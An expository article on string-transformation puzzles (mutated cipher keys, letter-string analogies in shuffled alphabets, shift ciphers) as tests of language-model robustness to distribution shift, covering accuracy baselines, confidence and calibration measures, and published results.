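# String-transformation puzzles as tests of how language models behave away from their training data

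## What the puzzles are and how drift, accuracy and confidence are measured

In a string-transformation task, the solver uses a rule to turn one string of symbols into another, or decides whether a string obeys a rule. Undoing a cipher is one example. Researchers give these puzzles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous collections of writing to predict the next piece of text. A short program can produce thousands of puzzles and mark the answers, and the experimenter can make the puzzles stranger in small steps.

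The small steps are the puzzles' main advantage. A model learns from a training distribution, which is the pattern of inputs and answers in its training data, including how often each occurs. Inputs that are rare or impossible under this distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). People who rely on a model want to know how quickly its answers get worse as inputs move further from the training distribution, and whether its confidence falls as well.

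A key maps each of the 26 letters to another letter. The familiar key moves every letter one place forward, so "lamp" becomes "mbnq" and "dish" becomes "ejti". The experimenter can change this key by shuffling the outputs of five letters, a, e, k, r and t, so that a becomes f instead of b. The prompt, the text that the model receives, includes the whole new key. "Dish" still becomes "ejti" because it contains none of the five letters, but "lamp" contains an a and now becomes "mfnq". Each changed entry is a mutation, and the experimenter sets the number of mutations, k, which is called the shift level.

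### Unusual strings and unusual rules

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in a test or in use. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred experiments on language programs, splits the probability of an input x with its answer y into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs appear, and p(y|x) describes which answer belongs to each. If only p(x) changes, the rule is the same but the strings are unusual, as when the one-place key is applied to "qzxv" instead of "lamp". Statisticians call this covariate shift. If only p(y|x) changes, familiar strings go with a new key, which is called label shift or concept shift. This also happens in ordinary language. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a review of software and positive in a review of mascara.

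Whether the mutated key changes the rule depends on what counts as the input. If x is only the four letters, the rule has changed. If x is the whole prompt, including the key, the right answer to that prompt was always "mfnq", and only the prompt is unusual. The review makes the general point that describing the task inside the input turns a label shift into a kind of shift that a model can handle without more training. The experimenter can't tell in advance whether a model will use the printed key, and so face only an odd input, or disregard it and face a rule it doesn't know.

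It is also unclear whether the decline should be gradual or abrupt. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models withstand mild shifts in their inputs but can degrade abruptly under severe ones, such as a move to another language or to highly specialized jargon. Testing at many levels of drift can show which pattern occurs.

### The dials

Image recognition has a well-known precedent for graded damage of this kind. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption (blur, fog, compression and so on), at five severities each, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They intended the 75 resulting versions for testing and discouraged training on them. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they divided each network's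 errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, on the same corruption.

Severity levels can be compared only within one kind of damage. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) added six new image corruptions and set their severity levels by how closely the damaged image resembled the original, but level 5 of the new corruptions was often harsher than level 5 of the natural ones. Likewise, five mutations in a key are not comparable in severity to five typos in a question.

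Letter puzzles have four common dials, and each of them moves something besides distance from the training data.

| Dial | Example | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Letters changed | "qzxv" in place of "lamp", or an alphabet in a new order | How the text divides into tokens, the units a model reads |
| Rule changed | k mutated entries in the key | Strings without mutated letters stay as easy as before |
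| Length or number of steps | "lamplight", or the key applied twice | More chances for a slip |
| Noise added | "lammp" or "lmp" | The puzzle may lose information needed to solve it |

Puzzles with more steps are harder even when every step is familiar, because each step is another chance for error. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all ten steps of a ten-step puzzle correctly about 60% of the time.

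Tests that vary the amount of noise usually alter ordinary questions. *LANTERN* (2026), for instance, duplicated or removed random letters in randomly chosen words, at three levels. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words and to 68.8% with typos in 75%, so more than half of the drop had occurred by the 5% setting. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a later model that reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5% at the 5% setting, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo.

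Heavy noise can also damage the question itself. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), human judges compared clean prompts with versions altered to imitate the English of second-language speakers. The meaning and key information survived in only 60% to 73% of cases, depending on the setting, so some of the lost accuracy there is due to damaged prompts rather than the model. The mutated key avoids this problem because the prompt contains everything a solver needs at every k.

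### How far has an input drifted?

The surest way to know how far a puzzle is from a model's training data is to control that data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch only on letter strings and operations on them, so the distance was known by construction. They measured it as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the running example, if a model has trained only on random four-letter strings with the one-place key, the distance between its training pairs and the mutated pairs is the chance that a string contains a mutated letter, which is 0.57 at k = 5.

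Suresh and colleagues did something similar with English. They trained a small model, letter by letter, on short stories written by GPT-4. They expected these stories to contain no typos, so any typo would be new to the model.

Even when the distance between test and training data is known, it doesn't measure difficulty. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained tiny networks to copy a repeated segment of 10 to 19 symbols, with some symbols much more common than others, then tested them on segments of 25 symbols, all equally common. The two-layer network learned the copying rule and made fewer errors on the unfamiliar sequences than on the familiar ones, because a longer repeated segment gives a stronger signal. The one-layer network learned only the symbol frequencies.

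A related design tests models that are already trained. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) put solved examples in the prompt and measured the distance between their distribution and that of the test strings. This distance is exact, but it doesn't show how far the test strings are from the model's original training data, whose contents are unknown.

Researchers can sometimes count how often a string appears in those data. *Infini-gram* (2024) is a search engine that reports how often any string occurs in several open collections of web text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used it to count word sequences in the text its models were trained on, and the release of *The COUNT* (2026) includes sequence counts for all of Dolma 3, another training collection. For a commercial model whose training data are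 secret, a count in open web text is a proxy for the count in the training data. A search for "mbnq" also counts only that string, but how often the model saw the rule may matter more, perhaps as a table, an explanation or a few lines of code.

The remaining method is to assume that a puzzle is rare in the training data because it looks odd. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is an early and influential example. The researchers distorted common words in five ways and had the model recover the originals. With 100 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 removed random punctuation from between the letters 67% of the time and restored cycled words ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably") about 38% of the time. It solved about 40% of the easier anagrams and 15% of the harder ones, and almost never reversed a word spelled backwards. Without examples, it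 scored at most 9% on any of the five tasks. The researchers inferred that the model was learning the tasks from the prompt, since such artificial tasks were unlikely to be in its training data, though they could not confirm this with certainty. They did check for arithmetic, and found 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text.

The assumption that these puzzles lie far from the training data was shaky in 2020 and is weaker now. Training collections cover much of the internet, including word games, cipher forums and programming exercises, and a published puzzle can end up in the next collection. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution (OOD) data as blurry for models with such broad training, and Song and colleagues call a mathematical account of OOD data in natural language elusive. A new string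 isn't necessarily far from the training data, since almost any twenty-word sentence is new and models process new sentences routinely. Text that looks strange doesn't necessarily cause failure either. In the experiments of *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 restored sentences almost flawlessly even when all the letters of each word were scrambled, though sentences offer context that GPT-3's single words did not, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Unless we know how far a puzzle is from the training data, a high score may reflect either a general skill or earlier practice, and a low score may only mean that the puzzle is hard.

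### Accuracy, and the score of a model that ignores the key

Exact match is the share of answers that are right in every character. Imagine a model that never uses the mutated key and keeps moving every letter one place forward. It is right only when the string avoids all k mutated letters. If each letter of the string is equally likely to be any of the 26, one letter avoids them with probability (26 − k)/26, and a four-letter string does so with probability

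((26 − k)/26)^4

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The string "mbnq" is one replacement away from the correct "mfnq", so its edit distance is 1, or 0.25 when divided by the string's length. For the model that ignores the key, the average is about k/26.

| Mutations (k) | Exact match | Average edit distance, divided by length |
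|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 43% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.77 |

The exact-match column falls smoothly even though this model has not adapted to any of the mutations. The smoothness comes entirely from the share of strings that the mutations happen to miss, but on a graph it looks like a model that copes with small changes and struggles with large ones. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence of anything until it is compared with this baseline. A model that applied each mutated entry correctly half of the time would score 67% at k = 5 and 14% at k = 20, and only the difference between those scores and the table's reflects adaptation.

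A more direct check is to score strings with mutated letters separately from strings without them. A model that ignores the key gets every string without mutated letters right and every other string wrong, which an average score hides. The baseline also depends on the strings, so the experimenter has to compute it on the actual test set. It is 18% for eight-letter strings at k = 5, and in real English words mutating e lowers it far more than mutating q, because e is much more common.

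Exact match and edit distance can give very different impressions of the same answers. Zhao and colleagues tested one of their models on new combinations of operations it knew, and exact match over the written steps and answer was 0.01%, with an edit distance of 0.13. On entirely new operations, the figures were 0% and 0.30. Exact match alone would have made the two cases look almost identical. Edit distance can be too lenient, because partial credit is easy to get. The model that ignores the key still gets 81% of its letters right at k = 5.

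### Confidence

Confidence is the probability that a model gives its own answer, and researchers read it in three ways.

Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that answers don't score lower just for being long. This can be misleading when answers are scored by exact match. If each of four letters is its own token with probability 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.95, but the probability of the whole string is 0.81. Token confidence also depends on the surrounding text. When Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed the context, average token confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

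Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how confident it is. It can be collected from any chatbot, even one that hides its token probabilities, but the results vary with how it is elicited. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) elicited it from small open models as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures correlated weakly at best, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 27% of those cases the same model passed on the question when a wrong answer carried a penalty.

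The remaining method is agreement among repeated samples. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times with some randomness, took the most common answer, and computed the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples with a given answer. Five identical answers give an entropy of zero, while four of "mbnq" and one of "mfnq" give 80% agreement and an entropy of 0.50 (with natural logarithms). In their tests on four commercial models, a wrong answer showed more disagreement than a right one 64% to 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. But agreement measures only consistency, so a model that ignores the key and writes the wrong answer "mbnq" all five times still gets 100% agreement.

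### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the model that ignores the key reports 95% confidence on every string. At k = 5 it is right 43% of the time, so its confidence is 52 points too high. At k = 10 the gap is 81 points. With no mutations, its confidence is 5 points too low. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found nearly this pattern in a small model that reads images. On very dark photographs, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while its stated confidence stayed near 87%.

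Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such gaps in one number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it a standard measure. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the example, all answers fall into the 95% bin, so ECE is 0.52.

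The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models to state their confidence, and five scored worse than that.

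The measures diverge once the model's confidence varies. Here are three ways the model that ignores the key could report confidence at k = 5 while giving the same answers.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every string | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 43% on every string | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% on strings without mutated letters, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0 |

Reporting 43% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score captures both calibration and this ability to tell answers apart, since it equals reliability (the squared calibration error) minus resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) plus uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy. For the constant 95% confidence, this is 0.28 − 0 + 0.24.

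Real data show the same split. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence after recalibration had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the average accuracy, but it had only half the resolution of agreement, which made its Brier score worse.

Pooling puzzles across shift levels can also make a model look well calibrated when it isn't. On an equal mix of puzzles at k = 0 and k = 20, the model that ignores the key has an overall accuracy of 50%. If it reports 50% confidence on every puzzle, its pooled ECE is close to zero, even though its confidence is 50 points too low at k = 0 and 50 points too high at k = 20. ECE has to be calculated separately at each shift level to show whether confidence falls with accuracy.

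## Letter-string analogies in reordered alphabets

If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m, because the example replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies, and he and Melanie Mitchell later built computer models of the process. The solver has to infer the rule from one example and apply it to new letters, whereas the prompt for the cipher in the previous section contains the whole key.

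The puzzles have no single correct answer. "Replace the last letter with e" also fits the example and turns i j k l into i j k e. Researchers mark as correct the more abstract answer, which most people prefer, so the scores partly measure agreement with human preferences.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six rules, which depend on the alphabet to different degrees.

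| Rule | Example | What the solver needs from the alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | The next letter |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | The next letter |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | The previous letter |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d | Nothing |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | The missing letter |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | The order of the letters shown |

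GPT-3 outscored the students, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times theirs, about the difference between 50% and 64% accuracy. Some puzzles added what Webb and colleagues call generalizations, such as digits in place of letters or a target string in reverse order. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse with each added generalization, and they tended to fail on the same types of puzzle. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

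That last part is hard to establish because many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, and GPT-3's training text contained the ordinary alphabet many times. A reordered alphabet keeps the logic of the puzzle but removes the familiar order.

### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, printed a shuffled alphabet above each puzzle, beginning x y l k w b f z t n. They also widened the step from one letter to two, so that x y l k becomes x y l b. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six rules, while 121 students at the University of Washington scored about as well as they did on the original puzzles. GPT-3 still did well on the other two rules, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West point out that a solver can follow both using only letters already in the string.

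They also offered another explanation for the similar error patterns that Webb and colleagues had found in people and models. People may write fewer worked solutions to puzzles they find hard, so a model that relies on its training data would struggle with the same puzzles.

On most rules, GPT-3 also lost accuracy when the step between letters widened in the ordinary alphabet, so the new order doesn't explain the whole drop. The experiment couldn't test whether accuracy falls gradually as the order moves further from the usual one, because it used only one reordered alphabet, which was completely shuffled.

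### Moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how much of the alphabet they shuffled, reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen letters and leaving the others in place. At each level they made seven alphabets, so that the results wouldn't depend on one shuffle, and wrote ten simple puzzles for each of six rules in each alphabet, for a total of 420 puzzles per level. They added 420 puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. To depart further from the ordinary alphabet, they made two "alphabets" of ten non-letter symbols each and wrote 40 successor and predecessor puzzles with them.

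Each of 263 people recruited online solved 14 puzzles. The models tested were 2022 and 2023 versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt included the alphabet, even when it was the ordinary one, and ended with an open bracket for the model to fill. People could look back at the alphabet for as long as they liked, but the models had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

One of the alphabets with two moved letters swaps b and u, so it begins a u c d e and ends s t b v w x y z. Suppose the example is a u c d → a u c e. The rule is to replace the last letter with its successor in the printed alphabet. If the target is i j k l, the answer is i j k m, as in the ordinary alphabet. A solver who never looked at the printed alphabet would still get this right, even though the example contains a moved letter. If the target is q r s t, the answer is q r s b, but that solver would wrongly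 write q r s u.

The shift level measures how many letters moved, not how many answers changed. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), an earlier version of the study, makes it possible to estimate how many answers changed. The answer to a successor puzzle depends on one pair of neighboring letters: the target's last letter and the letter after it. Seven alphabets contain 175 pairs of neighboring letters, and 28, 62, 111 and 164 of them included a moved letter at the four levels.

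A much larger share of puzzles contain a moved letter somewhere. A successor puzzle and its answer involve two runs of five letters. If the runs don't overlap and the n moved letters are chosen at random, the chance that none of the ten letters is a moved one is C(26 − n, 10)/C(26, 10), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Letters moved | Successor puzzles with a moved letter | Successor puzzles with a changed answer | Score of a solver who ignores the printed alphabet |
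|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 93% | 35% | 65% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% | 6% |

The last column serves the same purpose as the baseline for the mutated cipher key, and it assumes that the solver has guessed the rule. The numbers differ for the other rules. Removing a repeated letter gives the same answer in any alphabet, so a sixth of the simple puzzles have unchanged answers at every level. In a five-letter sorting puzzle, a moved letter in any position can change the answer. The answer changes about 35% of the time with two moved letters and 69% with five.

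### What people and models scored

People's accuracy was roughly constant across all the alphabets, including the symbols, and averaged 75% on the simple puzzles. The three models were less accurate with the reordered alphabets than with the ordinary one, and much less accurate still with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell graph the results for each alphabet and give exact figures for the averages across all of them, which were 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. Mitchell and others later reported that the GPT models scored about 60% in the ordinary alphabet. If that holds for GPT-4, it averaged a little over 40% in the altered ones.

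These averages don't show whether the models used the printed alphabet. The solver in the table that ignores the printed alphabet would average 58% on successor puzzles over the five levels, which is higher than any model's average over all the rules. The drop from letters to symbols is also hard to interpret, because there were only 40 symbol puzzles and they used only two of the six rules, so the mix of puzzles changed along with the alphabet.

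The researchers gathered more direct evidence by asking the models which letter came after or before a given letter in the printed alphabet. When at least one of the two letters had been moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly 100% of the time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 95% and 75%. GPT-3 scored 82% on the next letter, but OpenAI withdrew it before the researchers could test it on the previous letter. GPT-4, at least, could read a reordered alphabet but still failed many puzzles that used one.

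In the earlier version's breakdown by level, GPT-3.5 did worst when the fewest letters had been moved. For pairs that included a moved letter, it named the previous letter correctly 49% of the time with two letters moved, 72% with five, 92% with ten and 87% with twenty. It may have fallen back on the ordinary order when the alphabet was nearly ordinary, though the 49% figure comes from only 28 pairs and the other models showed no such trend. If the effect is real, items that involve a moved letter can be harder in a slightly changed alphabet than in a heavily changed one.

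Lewis and Mitchell also sorted samples of wrong answers by hand. In 39% of people's errors, the answer followed a different rule that also fit the example, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. Both models sometimes followed the ordinary alphabet instead of the printed one, which very few people did. This is the study's clearest sign of habit in the models, but the researchers list it among several kinds of error and don't give a count.

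Everyone did poorly on harder puzzles. A puzzle with three generalizations, for instance, might have the example a b c → a b d and the target l l x k k x j j x i i x, which doubles the letters, reverses their order and inserts an irrelevant x after each pair.

| Average accuracy | No generalizations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
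| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

With three generalizations, accuracy barely changed from one alphabet to the next for either people or models. The models' accuracy was already low, so this doesn't show that they are robust. The column for one generalization also makes GPT-3 look closer to people than it was, because the human average there includes symbol puzzles, on which people did much worse, and GPT-3's average doesn't.

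The study also weakens the original claim that GPT-3 beat humans in 2022, because that result depended on which humans took the test. In the ordinary alphabet, the study's participants did better on the simple puzzles than the Los Angeles students had, and they outscored the GPT models.

### Unfamiliar order or poor counting?

Hodel and West, like Lewis and Mitchell, think the drop shows that the models depend on familiar material, having learned procedures that work for the ordinary alphabet but don't transfer to a new one. Lewis and Mitchell allow that the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, but they are blunter in the University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025): "GPT models often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension." The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the problem to difficulty in retrieving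 relevant knowledge, abstracting from it and recasting the problem in a new form. The journal version of Lewis and Mitchell's study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), limits its claims to the GPT family, as its new title indicates.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attribute language models' failures on these puzzles to difficulty with counting. They argue that a solver has to find the position of each letter to see how far apart two letters are in a shuffled alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. A model could then fail these puzzles even if it were good at analogies.

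They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, with steps of one and two. In one puzzle, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the target is k w b f. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, counting from zero as programs do:

- q a h v is 12, 13, 14, 15
- q a h m is 12, 13, 14, 17

It found that the last letter had moved up two positions. It then wrote code to go from f, at position 6, to t, at position 8, and answered k w b t. The prompt hadn't mentioned code or positions.

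GPT-4 did about as well as the human participants when it could run code, but its accuracy was 21.7% when it couldn't. The code-running version scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use code, so the improvement came from running code and not from another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step in words helped somewhat, but it still did worse than both people and the version with code. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

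Doing about as well as people was not a high standard in this experiment. The 2024 preprint of Webb, Holyoak and Lu's reply lists the errors by rule, which implies that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. People averaged 51.5% with a step of two. Hodel and West's students had done much better on such puzzles, possibly because their sample problem used the shuffled alphabet and the one in the later experiment didn't.

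The errors were also very uneven. GPT-4 with code got none of the 20 fix-the-sequence puzzles right, although 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. For example, if a b c w e becomes a b c d e, a solver may conclude that the fourth letter should become d, and change i j k x m to i j k d m instead of i j k l m. GPT-4 also failed nine of the ten puzzles that involved extending a sequence with a step of two. Each time it assumed a step of one without running code to check. In the tenth puzzle it ran the code and answered correctly.

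Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. In their view, nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet to see which letter follows it. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of these puzzles, and that the code turns an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 recast the puzzles without being told to.

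If the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity, accuracy should depend on how common the order is, even when there is little to count. If it comes from counting, accuracy should depend on how much searching the list requires, and a tool that finds positions should restore it. The code experiment confirms this last prediction but can't rule out the familiarity explanation, because the code supplies a familiar format as well as doing the counting.

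Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new shuffled alphabet, which the model can't have seen in a published problem set, and got nearly the same accuracy. This result counts against the strongest version of the familiarity reading, in which the models only imitate puzzles they have seen.

The next-letter checks are also inconclusive, because they show only that GPT-4 could apply "next letter" when the question named the relation. In an analogy, the solver must first recognize the relation in the example, and GPT-4's score of 10.8% on distances between letters suggests that it failed at this step.

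### Children, Greek letters and symbols

A comparison with children helps to separate the two readings. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026), tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. The puzzles were shorter than in the earlier studies and came in three alphabets: Latin, Greek and a list of keyboard symbols that began * @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {. One puzzle took these forms:

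- Latin: a b → a c, so g h → g i
- Greek: α β → α γ, so ζ η → ζ θ
- Symbols: * @ → * %, so ~ $ → ~ {

The prompts spelled out the Greek letters as words ("alpha", "beta"), which the models could list in order on request. Each model completed 55 runs with slightly different puzzles, so that its results could be compared with those of a group of people.

| Average accuracy | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
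|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did better than the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. Practice may have helped people keep their scores up, since each new alphabet repeated the same five puzzles in the same order. The models also had their earlier puzzles and answers in context, but in a smaller follow-up, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 did better on the symbols without this history.

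The symbol list was much shorter than the Latin alphabet, so it should have been easier to count through. The models did worse with it, which counts against a pure counting explanation. Claude 3.5 also did about equally well in all three alphabets when asked directly which symbol came before or after another, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell by 22 points from Latin to symbols. But all the models did worse when asked about a symbol two places away, as the counting explanation predicts.

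Stevenson and colleagues' most useful test, a small one in the appendix, put the symbols in the order of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. This order appears in character tables and programming references, so the models' training data may well include it. Only the order changed, and the amount of counting stayed the same. Claude 3.5 improved from 40% to 72% and Gemma-2 from 4% to 36%, while GPT-4o stayed at 60% and Llama-3.1 rose only from 20% to 28%. The samples were small, with standard errors of up to ten percentage points, but counting doesn't easily explain the two large gains.

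Some failures have little to do with either reading. Both people and models were least accurate on predecessor puzzles, which require the previous letter in the alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) found the same weakness in the ordinary alphabet. After two solved examples, a Gemma model produced the correct new first letter in only 23.6% of predecessor puzzles, though it always copied the unchanged last letter. A low score on predecessor puzzles in a reordered alphabet is evidence of a shift effect only if the same model did better in the ordinary alphabet.

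The evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations. Difficulty with counting explains much of GPT-4's trouble with the fully shuffled alphabet, and familiarity explains why some models did better when a list of the same length followed a known order. The two are connected because a model that has memorized the ordinary alphabet doesn't need to search for the letter after l, but in a new alphabet it does. An unfamiliar order may therefore hurt performance by requiring a search that the model does badly.

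### Reasoning models in 2026

The models discussed so far all date from 2024 or earlier, and most had to answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, in which they can search through a printed alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on the benchmark from Webb and colleagues' reply, with 600 puzzles at each step size. GPT-5.4 ran at its high reasoning setting and the others at their providers' default settings.

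| Model | Step of one | Step of two | Weakest rule with a step of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extend the sequence (93%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | Fix the sequence (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sort (30%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | Fix the sequence (3%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | Fix the sequence (7%) |

Some language models can now solve letter-string analogies in a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 without code had scored 21.7% on this benchmark, and people averaged 51.5% with a step of two. Four of the five models beat that human average. GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes, and even at its low reasoning setting it scored 89.3% with a step of one.

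GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the step widened to two places, and people also found the wider step harder. The alphabet was the same in both conditions, so unfamiliar order alone can't explain the model's loss. Finding a letter two places away takes more searching, which fits the counting explanation, but a wider step also makes the rule harder to recognize.

Some of the lowest scores may exaggerate the models' weakness. On fix-the-sequence puzzles, GPT-4 with code had usually followed another valid rule, but Long and colleagues scored answers by exact match, so such answers counted as wrong. Without these puzzles, Kimi-K3 would average 93% with a step of two instead of 85%.

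The experiment also doesn't show whether reordering the alphabet lowers accuracy, because Long and colleagues tested one shuffled alphabet and not the ordinary one. GLM-5.3's 58.7% could therefore reflect the unfamiliar order or a general difficulty with the puzzles. The benchmark had also been public for more than two years, so newer models may have trained on its alphabet or on papers that discuss it. Repeating Lewis and Mitchell's design, with new alphabets at every level of shuffling and the ordinary alphabet for comparison, would show whether the best reasoning models still lose accuracy as the order becomes less familiar.

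## Shift ciphers: the same procedure with common and rare keys

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at a after z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12, it becomes "efmk". The solver decodes both words by the same procedure, moving each letter back by the stated number of places, but a shift of 13 appears online far more often. Forum users call it rot-13 and use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, while a shift of 12 has no such use.

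A rare shift keeps the alphabet in its usual order, so the solver doesn't have to search through an unfamiliar one, as it would with a reordered alphabet. Going from a shift of 13 to one of 12 changes almost nothing except how often the key appears in the training data. The size of the shift doesn't measure distance from that data, since a shift of 13 is far more common there than a shift of 2.

### Three probabilities

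McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024) that training on next-word prediction affects how models perform even on tasks with a fixed rule. They expected accuracy to depend on three probabilities.

| Probability | Meaning in a shift cipher | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How often text illustrates this shift | Mentions of the shift in C4, a public collection of web text |
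| Output | How likely the correct answer is as a piece of text | The probability that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gives it |
| Input | How likely the text to be transformed is | Also from GPT-2 |

A puzzle can differ from the training data by having an unusual input string (low input probability), an unusual rule (low task probability) or an unusual correct answer (low output probability). The last is easy to overlook, because two rot-13 messages can look equally garbled and use the same familiar key, while one decodes to an ordinary sentence and the other to a strange one.

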